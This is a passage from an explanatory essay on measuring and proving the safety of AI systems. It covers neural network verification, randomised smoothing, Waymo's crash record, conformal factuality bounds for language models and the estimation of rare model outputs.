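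Researchers are working on better properties. One benchmark in the 2026 contest tests whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A new file format for the contest lets engineers state properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. They could use it to ask whether a retrained network's output ever differs from its predecessor's.

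Someone still has to identify the properties that matter. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because its developers already had a table of good advice to compare the networks with, whereas no such table exists for a network that recognises pedestrians.

### The network is one part of a moving system

The properties described so far each concern the network's output for a single input. But whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, because each turn changes the network's next input. Engineers call a check of single outputs open-loop, and a check of the network together with the aircraft it steers closed-loop.

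Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out a closed-loop analysis of the ACAS Xu networks. They rounded the possible situations to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. They found the system unsafe even under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and manoeuvres ideally, and an intruder that flies straight. This result concerns an early prototype and a simplified model of flight, so it doesn't show that the original table is unsafe. But it shows that networks can satisfy many sensible open-loop properties and still fail at their main task.

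Closed-loop proofs are possible for small systems. One benchmark in the 2026 contest combines a controller, the equations of motion and a *safety certificate* into a single network. The certificate is another learned function, which marks out a set of safe states. The verifier must show that every state in this set respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system out of it. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. Three programs solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

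The systems in that benchmark have two to six state variables, and the guarantee depends on their equations of motion. In another benchmark, the model of a small drone's motion is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the physics. A proof of stability then applies to the approximation, and it applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Computers round, and verifiers have bugs

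In the two-unit example, the largest possible y in exact arithmetic is 0.5. A computer that rounds its intermediate results might still output 0.50000001 for some x, which would violate the bound that the engineer had correctly proved.

The Reluplex verifier also uses rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated from the original equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

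Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They developed an efficient way to search for inputs that violate properties a complete verifier has supposedly proved, and found such inputs for an existing network. They also designed networks that cause another type of verifier to give wrong answers. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter only where an output lies very close to the limit, but an attacker can search for those inputs.

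Engineers can leave a margin. If they need y to stay below 0.6 and prove that it stays below 0.59, ordinary rounding will not matter in a network this small. They can also build a verifier that allows for the largest possible rounding error at every step. The developers of PyRAT, one of the programs that solved all the ACAS Xu problems, say that it does this on ordinary processors. Jia and Rinard insist that the verifier must account for rounding in the network as well as in its own calculations. That is harder if the network runs on different machines, which may round differently.

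The contest has this problem too. Ladner and colleagues check every claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, they do not penalise the program that claimed the counterexample. They acknowledge that in such borderline cases they cannot define a valid counterexample independently of the software.

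Ordinary programming errors are another risk. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished program with a known bug gave 955 of the 1,135 in total. A false counterexample is easy to catch because the organisers only have to run the network on it. They normally notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, so some benchmarks include problems whose answers their designers know in advance.

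The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A simple checker is easier to trust than a fast and complicated verifier. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, took second place in the contest. Independent checking seems especially valuable for programs made this way. Until such checks are routine, a user should include the chance of a faulty verifier in d, the probability that a guarantee's assumptions fail.

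### Certifying a region by adding noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid analysing the network's units by replacing the classifier with a *smoothed classifier* that is easier to make claims about. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier is most likely to give a picture after random noise is added to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To estimate this label, the method adds noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original classifier on each copy and takes the most common result.

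Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability for the runner-up, B. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every picture within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original. To measure the distance between two pictures, one squares the change in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

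The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. If the picture moves by a distance r, the probability of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R, so A is guaranteed to remain more probable than B for any r less than R.

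Suppose σ is 0.5, and the original classifier labels 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign" every time. By the rule for failure-free tests, the engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.9931. All the other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.0069, so

R = (0.5/2) × (2.46 − (−2.46)) = 1.23.

With 10,000 identical labels instead of 1,000, the radius would be 1.60, so ten times as much computation would extend it by less than a third.

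The formula is deterministic, but it uses pA and pB, which the engineer has to estimate from a random sample. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the certificate as a probabilistic guarantee. A certificate covers every picture within the radius, but an unlucky sample can make the radius too large. At 99.9% confidence, an engineer who certifies 10,000 pictures should expect up to ten faulty certificates. The chance of error comes from the noise sampled during certification, not from which pictures arrive in use.

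Sampling can also cause an error when the classifier is in use. A computer can't calculate the most probable label exactly, so it has to estimate it with another vote, which may pick the wrong label if pA and pB are close. Each answer also requires many runs of the original network.

The method's big advantage is that it works with an original classifier of any size, because the engineer needs only the classifier's outputs. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier labelled 49% of the test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

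A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. An ImageNet picture typically has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If all of them change equally, a distance of 0.5 allows each to change by 0.0013, about a third of one of the 256 brightness levels. A sticker that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 each moves the picture by a distance of about 16, far outside the certified region.

The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every noisy copy of a stop sign as a speed limit sign gets the same certified radius as one that labels every copy correctly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have adapted the method to regions of other shapes but have also published negative results about it.

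### Why these methods do not yet cover a language model

Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they are transformers, a type of network that uses *attention* to decide how strongly each part of the input affects the others. Attention multiplies values that depend on the input and passes them through a curved function called softmax, so it does not divide into simple on and off cases. Verifiers have to enclose the curves between straight lines, and the resulting errors can grow from layer to layer. Among 2026 papers on this problem, *Vertex-Softmax* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* focus on the attention step, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* focuses on improving the approximation in stages.

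The two transformers in the 2026 contest classify small pictures and have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times as large. The designers gave the contest transformers only two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. Both transformers label only about 60% of pictures correctly. The verifier has to show that the label stays the same under a change of 1/255 in every pixel value.

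*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal verifiers so far work only on small networks, but expects them to eventually be able to check individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for another approach using weighted automata, which are simpler mathematical machines whose behaviour theorists understand better.

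Even with faster verifiers, language models would still lack an agreed mathematical description of the input region or the forbidden output. For ACAS Xu, the region is a range of distances, angles and speeds. For a request in English, the natural region would be all the requests that mean the same thing, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* finds that no adequate mathematical model of such rewordings exists. Counting altered letters doesn't work. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by only a few letters but have very different consequences, while two requests with the same meaning may share no words.

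The contest's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much researchers can do with text by simplifying the problem. Its designers started with sentences such as requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They varied each sentence by changing letters and words, and by having a language model paraphrase it. Another language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all the variations of a sentence. The verifiers' task is to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

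Such a proof covers the classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces its numerical inputs. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning and points that correspond to no sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen requests before they reach a larger model. That is a reasonable use, but the larger model's answers remain unverified.

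The forbidden output is harder still to define. Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and why. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller, for example, is useful to most patients but could help someone plan an overdose. Engineers could let a second model decide which answers are unsafe, and try to prove that the language model never produces one that the second model rejects. The guarantee would then include all of the second model's mistakes, and Larsen's two judging models often disagreed.

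Randomised smoothing would meet a similar difficulty. Engineers could make many copies of a request, delete or replace random words in each, take a majority vote on whether the model refuses, and certify that changing a few words of the request will not alter the result. The certificate would not cover a request that an attacker has completely rewritten. The vote also works only when there are a few fixed labels, because a thousand noisy copies of a request for an essay would produce a thousand different essays, with no majority.

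Some narrow properties can be stated exactly, such as that a model never prints a particular password. Even these are difficult to prove, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. They are also easy to get around, because a model that never prints the password could still spell it backwards.

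## Driverless cars: a failure rate measured on the road

Nobody can list every situation a driverless car will meet, so proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks cannot cover the whole car. Its operator can instead let it drive and count the crashes. This works better for cars than for aircraft, because minor crashes are common. But fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers, so measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles.

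### How many miles a death rate needs

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. By the testing rule, the distance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles.

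A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate precisely, or showing that the cars are modestly safer than human drivers, would take many more miles.

| What the driving has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
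|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The test in the last row has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99. A shorter test could not reliably detect this difference in death rates.

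*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it has little effect on a test in which about 100 deaths are expected. The objection does matter for cars that are much safer than human drivers. By an exact calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of being shown to be safer within 578 million miles.

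Kalra and Paddock also noted that the human rate changes over time. It had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence arrived.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. They drove them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, mostly as a public taxi service, so deployment has provided the evidence that nobody could collect beforehand.

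For comparison, Waymo takes human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would make its rate look almost twice as bad as it is.

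| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals follow from those counts if we treat the human rates as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark.

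One such error could come from crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction. The other two rows have no correction, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. The figure for serious injuries could change more easily because it is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves out any crash whose police report it has not yet obtained. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

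The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, they were 9 and 13, too small a difference to rule out chance.

Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion, and Waymo does not compare them separately. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash, in August, falls outside the areas and period that Waymo's data cover. Two deaths in 271 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million at 95% confidence, about twice the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, so the true rate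 could be far below the human rate or well above it.

### Independent evidence and objections

Waymo's own researchers developed most of this analysis, but they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and released the data, so outsiders can check the calculations. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general.

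The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. The Waymo rate is based on only 64 crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The 95% interval for the reduction, accounting only for chance, is about 60% to 76%.

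The analysis was independent, but the crash reports came from the operators, and IIHS had to judge from their written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. The results also differed by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, since they cover different crashes and periods, but the gap shows how much the measured reduction depends on the choice of outcome and benchmark.

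Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises comparisons between cars in low-risk conditions and human averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo's comparison avoids the crudest form of this error by using local data and excluding freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers. But it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the comparison is biased against Waymo. The record also includes little or no driving in snow and too little on freeways for a comparison, so it supports no claim about either.

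Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the bar far too low. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on road safety today, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The Swiss Re study partly addresses the objection, because Waymo's claims for bodily injury were still 90% lower than those for people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. It doesn't show how Waymo would compare with a careful driver in such a car.

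Koopman also warns that an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. But a smaller group, such as wheelchair users or children near schools, could still be worse off without it showing in these categories.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

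Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions. The total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so the cars drove more than half of the present total in the following nine months. The pooled rate is an average over past versions, and it applies to the next version only if we assume that version is no worse.

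An update can weaken that assumption because the new software may respond differently to the same situation and may also get the car into different situations. For example, a car that brakes earlier may avoid some collisions in front of it but end up with other drivers closer behind it.

Much of this evidence would be lost if it had to be collected again for each version. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. One month without a death would support an upper bound for that version of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

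A bad update is quick to detect when it increases a common type of failure. Over 50 million miles, about three months of driving, a version that doubled the rate of injury crashes would have about 67 of them instead of 34. If it doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck.

Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to measure the overall effect of a technology. Before each software release, the company evaluates it against its own acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that the risk is reasonable. It uses the road record afterwards to check whether this process works, not to approve new software. This is sensible, but it means confidence in the newest version depends largely on the company's internal tests.

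### Using past miles to justify the next ones

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such tests with a record of safe operation. A standard Bayesian calculation starts from how likely each possible failure rate is. Assessors seldom know that much, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that convenient assumptions, such as treating every rate as equally likely, can give dangerously optimistic results. In the conservative method, assessors state only the belief they can defend. Of all the full sets of probabilities consistent with that belief, the calculation uses the one that gives the worst prediction.

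Suppose engineers are 90% confident, after testing a new version, that it contains no new fault that could cause a serious crash. The cars then drive 10 million miles without such a crash. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that the cars would have got through those miles anyway. The probability that the fault causes a crash in the next t million miles is

0.1 × x × (1 − x^(t/10)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x).

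The value of x is unknown. If it is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have caused a crash already, and if it is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably do no harm for a long time. For the next 10 million miles, the worst value of x is about 0.49, which corresponds to a fault that causes a crash every 14 million miles on average. The table gives the worst case for each distance.

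| Further driving | Largest probability that a new fault causes a serious crash |
|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.37% |
| 10 million miles | 2.6% |
| 100 million miles | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

Before the first mile, the engineers would have had to allow for the full 10% even over a short distance, because the fault could have caused a crash immediately. Ten million safe miles therefore strongly support driving one million more, but give little support for unlimited use. If the next million miles are also safe, the engineers can repeat the calculation with 11 million. If they made each stage a tenth as long as the record so far, they would more than double the total distance in eight stages, and they could stop at the first sign of a fault.

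The result depends heavily on the initial 90% confidence. At 50%, the bound for the next million miles would be 2.6% instead of 0.37%. Zhao and colleagues want to derive the initial confidence from evidence about how developers built, trained and verified the network, but they list several steps of that argument as open problems. Their method also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which would no longer hold after another update or a move to a snowy city. Researchers are trying to extend the method to such changes.

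Zhao and colleagues describe a common practice that follows the same reasoning. An operator deploys a system with restrictions while the evidence is thin, and relaxes them as confidence grows. Tesla, for example, recently let its robotaxis in Austin run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on how to avoid pets in the dark. But relaxing a restriction changes the conditions, so a record from before 10 p.m. is weaker evidence about driving between 10 and 11.

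### Proving a bound with the help of simulation

Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones and put nobody at risk, but a simulator may leave out the causes of real crashes. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to account for that. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car or a robot. He, Fan and colleagues think it is impractical to prove that such a system is safe in every situation, and would instead prove that its residual risk is below a stated limit. They calculate this risk like Ladkin and Littlewood's probability of failure on demand, but use scenarios (sequences of events) instead of single inputs.

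Their plan divides the scenarios into two groups. Engineers use formal verification to show that the system never fails in one region of scenarios, and estimate the risk in all the others by simulating a random sample. The larger the verified region, the less risk is left to estimate. For the rest, it is enough to show that

simulated failure rate + sampling error + error in the model of the system + error in the model of its surroundings < limit.

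Suppose the limit for a car is 0.10 serious crashes per million miles. The simulated rate is 0.02, and the three errors are at most 0.01 for sampling and 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The rate and the errors add up to 0.11, so the proof fails. Ten times as many simulated miles would reduce the sampling error to about 0.003 and the total to 0.103. Even unlimited simulation would only bring the total down to 0.10, which is not below the limit, so the engineers need a better model of the car or the traffic.

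This is a useful correction to safety claims that report only the number of simulated miles. But it is still a research plan, and He and colleagues do not apply it to a real car. They acknowledge that the error in the model of the surroundings is hard to measure because real traffic varies so much. Measuring it requires data about how often dangerous situations occur on real roads, and the rarest may appear only after hundreds of millions of miles. The method could reduce road testing but is unlikely to replace it.

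He and colleagues also want developers to lower the limit step by step as the system improves. A higher limit at the start means accepting more failures, which is reasonable only if those early failures do limited harm.

### Why early failures were acceptable

Staged deployment let Waymo gather evidence that it could not have obtained in advance, but also exposed passengers and other road users to a system with an unknown death rate. That risk was defensible because the early failures were limited in scale, visible and correctable.

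A small fleet limits how much harm a fault can do before anyone notices it. Waymo's researchers published an early comparison with human drivers after its cars had driven 7.1 million miles. A fault that caused one serious crash per million miles would have caused about seven by then, whereas in today's fleet it would cause about 17 a month.

Car crashes are also hard to miss. US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and these reports made the IIHS study possible. The Los Angeles Times used them to count 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, more than 80% of them without apparent injury. Crashes may become harder to track as fleets grow, because IIHS classified them by reading each report, a method that *Rise of the machines* calls unsustainable.

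When an operator discovers a fault, it can withdraw the cars, restrict where they drive or change the software. This can't help people who have already been hurt, but it protects everyone else, which no response could do after an irreversible failure. However, a software update can also spread a new fault through the whole fleet overnight. An operator can keep most of the protection that a small fleet once provided by sending each version to a few cars first.

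## Language models: bounding errors and estimating rare failures

Waymo can learn its cars' injury rate by counting crashes, but a language model's false statements often go unnoticed, so developers depend more on tests in which someone checks the answers. If errors are fairly common, conformal prediction can use a few hundred checked answers to bound the error rate. It can't do this for failures that occur once in a billion answers, so researchers are trying to estimate those from other evidence, such as how close a model comes to failing.

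### Setting a threshold from checked answers

Conformal prediction makes a system more cautious until its error rate falls to a level, a, that the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the theory to decades of work by Vovk and his collaborators. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Like randomised smoothing, it treats the model as a black box, so it works for a language model of any size.

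In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used conformal prediction to remove false claims from a language model's answers. They split each answer into separate claims and gave each claim a confidence score. Deleting the low-scoring claims reduces errors, and conformal prediction sets the cutoff score.

1. Collect n questions of the kind that users will ask, and let the model answer them.
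2. Check every claim against a trusted source. For each answer, record r, the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if every claim was true. Deleting all claims with a score of r or less would leave only true ones.
3. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. In use, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

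The guarantee is

P(all remaining claims in a new answer are true) ≥ 1 − a.

If no two values of r are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), so with many examples the method is hardly stricter than necessary.

Suppose n is 19. In 11 of the 19 answers the model made no false claim, so r is 0. In the other eight, r is 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.76, 0.82 and 0.97. For an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest value of r is 0.82. A new answer contains four claims, which score 0.95, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.40. The system keeps the two above 0.82 and deletes the other two, even though both may be true.

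The guarantee follows from counting positions. The new answer's r is unknown, but if the answer is like the 19 checked ones, its r is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined list. A false claim survives only if the new r is larger than 0.82, which would put it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%.

### Why one error in a billion needs a billion examples

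To lower the error rate in this example to 5%, the system must use the 19th value, 0.97, as its threshold, which deletes all four claims in the new answer. At 1%, k is 20, but the list has only 19 values, so the guarantee holds only if the system deletes every claim in every answer.

A usable threshold exists only if k is no larger than n. This means (n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/a − 1.

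An error rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 checked answers, and a rate of one in a billion needs 999,999,999.

Even with that many examples, the assurance is weaker than the 3/p rule provides. As Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge, the bound is an average over the sets of examples a tester might draw. Some sets contain no bad cases and produce a threshold that is too low. With the minimum number of examples and a small a, the true error rate can exceed a about 37% of the time. To be 95% confident in a particular threshold, the tester needs about 3/a examples, or 300 for an error rate of 1%. All users share that threshold, so an unlucky set of examples affects them all.

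### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. Deleting claims one at a time works less well for reasoning, because removing one step of a proof can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by keeping a step only together with the steps it depends on. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% correctness under this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims. These results are useful for a writing assistant, but an error in one answer out of ten is close to IDx-DR's miss rate and many orders of magnitude above the rates for aircraft and reactors.

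The percentages can also mislead, because an answer with no claims left in it counts as correct. The same problem arises with abstention, where a system either gives its whole answer or declines to answer. If a system receives 100 questions, declines 80, and gets 10 of the other 20 wrong, it meets a target of wrong answers to at most 10% of questions, but half of the answers users receive are wrong. A developer who quotes the error rate should also state how many answers the system withholds.

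The guarantee also depends on the people or programs that check the examples. If a second language model does the checking and misses some false claims, the bound applies to that model's verdicts rather than to whether the claims are actually true.

### Why an average does not protect each user

The argument about positions in a list works only if the checked examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, as with cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. A tester's questions from January and a user's question from June may not be exchangeable, because the topics people ask about change. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically.

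The system's own performance can also make exchangeability fail. If users learn that the system handles tax questions well, they may start to bring it harder questions than those in the examples.

Even if nothing changes, the guarantee covers only the average, like the sensitivity measured for IDx-DR. If 10% of the questions to a medical assistant concern rare drugs, the assistant can get 55% of those wrong and still meet a 10% error target, as long as it gets only 5% of the others wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto say factuality for any one user or subject may differ significantly from the target.

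*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* reports a proof that, for an arbitrary continuous distribution, no method can guarantee the error rate for every individual input. Roughly, a tester who never sees the same input twice would need assumptions about how inputs resemble each other to estimate the error rate on any one of them.

A tester can give each group its own guarantee by setting a separate threshold for it, but every group then needs its own 1/a − 1 examples. At an error rate of 1%, a system that covers 200 topics would need at least 19,800 checked answers, and someone would have to decide in advance which topics matter.

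### Estimating a probability without observing the event

Some failures are so serious that developers want their probability to be far lower than checking a sample of answers could establish. Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, defined this problem precisely in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and called it low probability estimation. Given a model, the exact distribution of its inputs, and a yes-or-no test for the bad output, the task is to estimate the probability of that output when it is too rare for random sampling to detect.

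Wu and Hilton tested four methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as English words or pieces of computer code, with each token chosen independently. The "failure" was that the model chose one particular next token. This event is harmless, but they could measure its true probability using about 4.3 billion random inputs. They picked target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Random sampling with so few runs would usually find nothing, since even an event with a probability of 10^-5 would occur only 0.66 times on average.

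Two of the four methods use importance sampling, in which the tester generates inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then corrects for how much more common they are in the test than in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails exactly when a request contains two particular words, and each word appears in one request in 1,000, independently of the other. The true failure rate is then one in a million. If the tester generates requests in which each word appears half of the time, still independently, a quarter of them will cause a failure. Requests with both words are (0.5/0.001)² = 250,000 times as common in this test as in ordinary use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/250,000. The estimate is 0.25/250,000, or one in a million, and it takes only a few hundred runs.

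Finding the two words is the hard part. Wu and Hilton's methods use the network's gradients, which show roughly how much each change to the input would raise the score of the target token. One method adjusts every position in the input separately. The other moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. If the search finds no input that causes the failure, the estimate is zero, however likely the failure is.

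The other two methods don't need to find a failure. They extrapolate from the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. The better of the two splits these numbers into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines the favourable part from one input with the remainder from another. This produces many more combinations than runs. If two dice are independent, for example, 100 rolls of the pair provide 10,000 combinations, enough to estimate the chance of a total that never came up. Similarly, 65,536 runs of the model yield 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is wrong if the two parts are not independent.

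Both kinds of method did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The combining method came next, and a method that fitted a normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Among the importance samplers, adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the step-by-step search worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

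They remain interested in methods that do not search for failures, because some failures may be impossible to find. Their example is a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from an output. The probability of a given output is still easy to estimate, because the outputs behave as if random. Such methods might also offer a new way to make models safer, since developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure they have never produced.

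The experiment is a long way from a safety guarantee. A developer who feared a single token could block it, as Wu and Hilton point out, but the failures that people worry about involve long texts or sequences of actions. The experiment's inputs were also strings of independent tokens, which real requests are not. Because many of the raw estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton scored the methods only after applying a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which someone who needs the estimate would not have.

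Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raised this last objection and proposed scoring the methods in a way that accepts estimates of zero. They also developed an estimator that breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one case in ten comes within some distance of failing, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for nine stages, the probability of failure is 10^-9. At each stage, the method keeps the cases that came closest and generates new ones like them. It does this with the numbers inside the network rather than with texts, so it doesn't have to find a request that causes the failure.

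The new method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's combining method. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it gave better estimates for the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally good ones for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method with that tendency may be preferable for auditing catastrophic failures. This is sensible, but a method that usually overestimates still does not provide an upper bound. The new method also relies on a fitted description of the network's typical internal states, and nobody can check how well that description holds in the rarest cases. The tests used only small transformers.

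### Extrapolating from near misses

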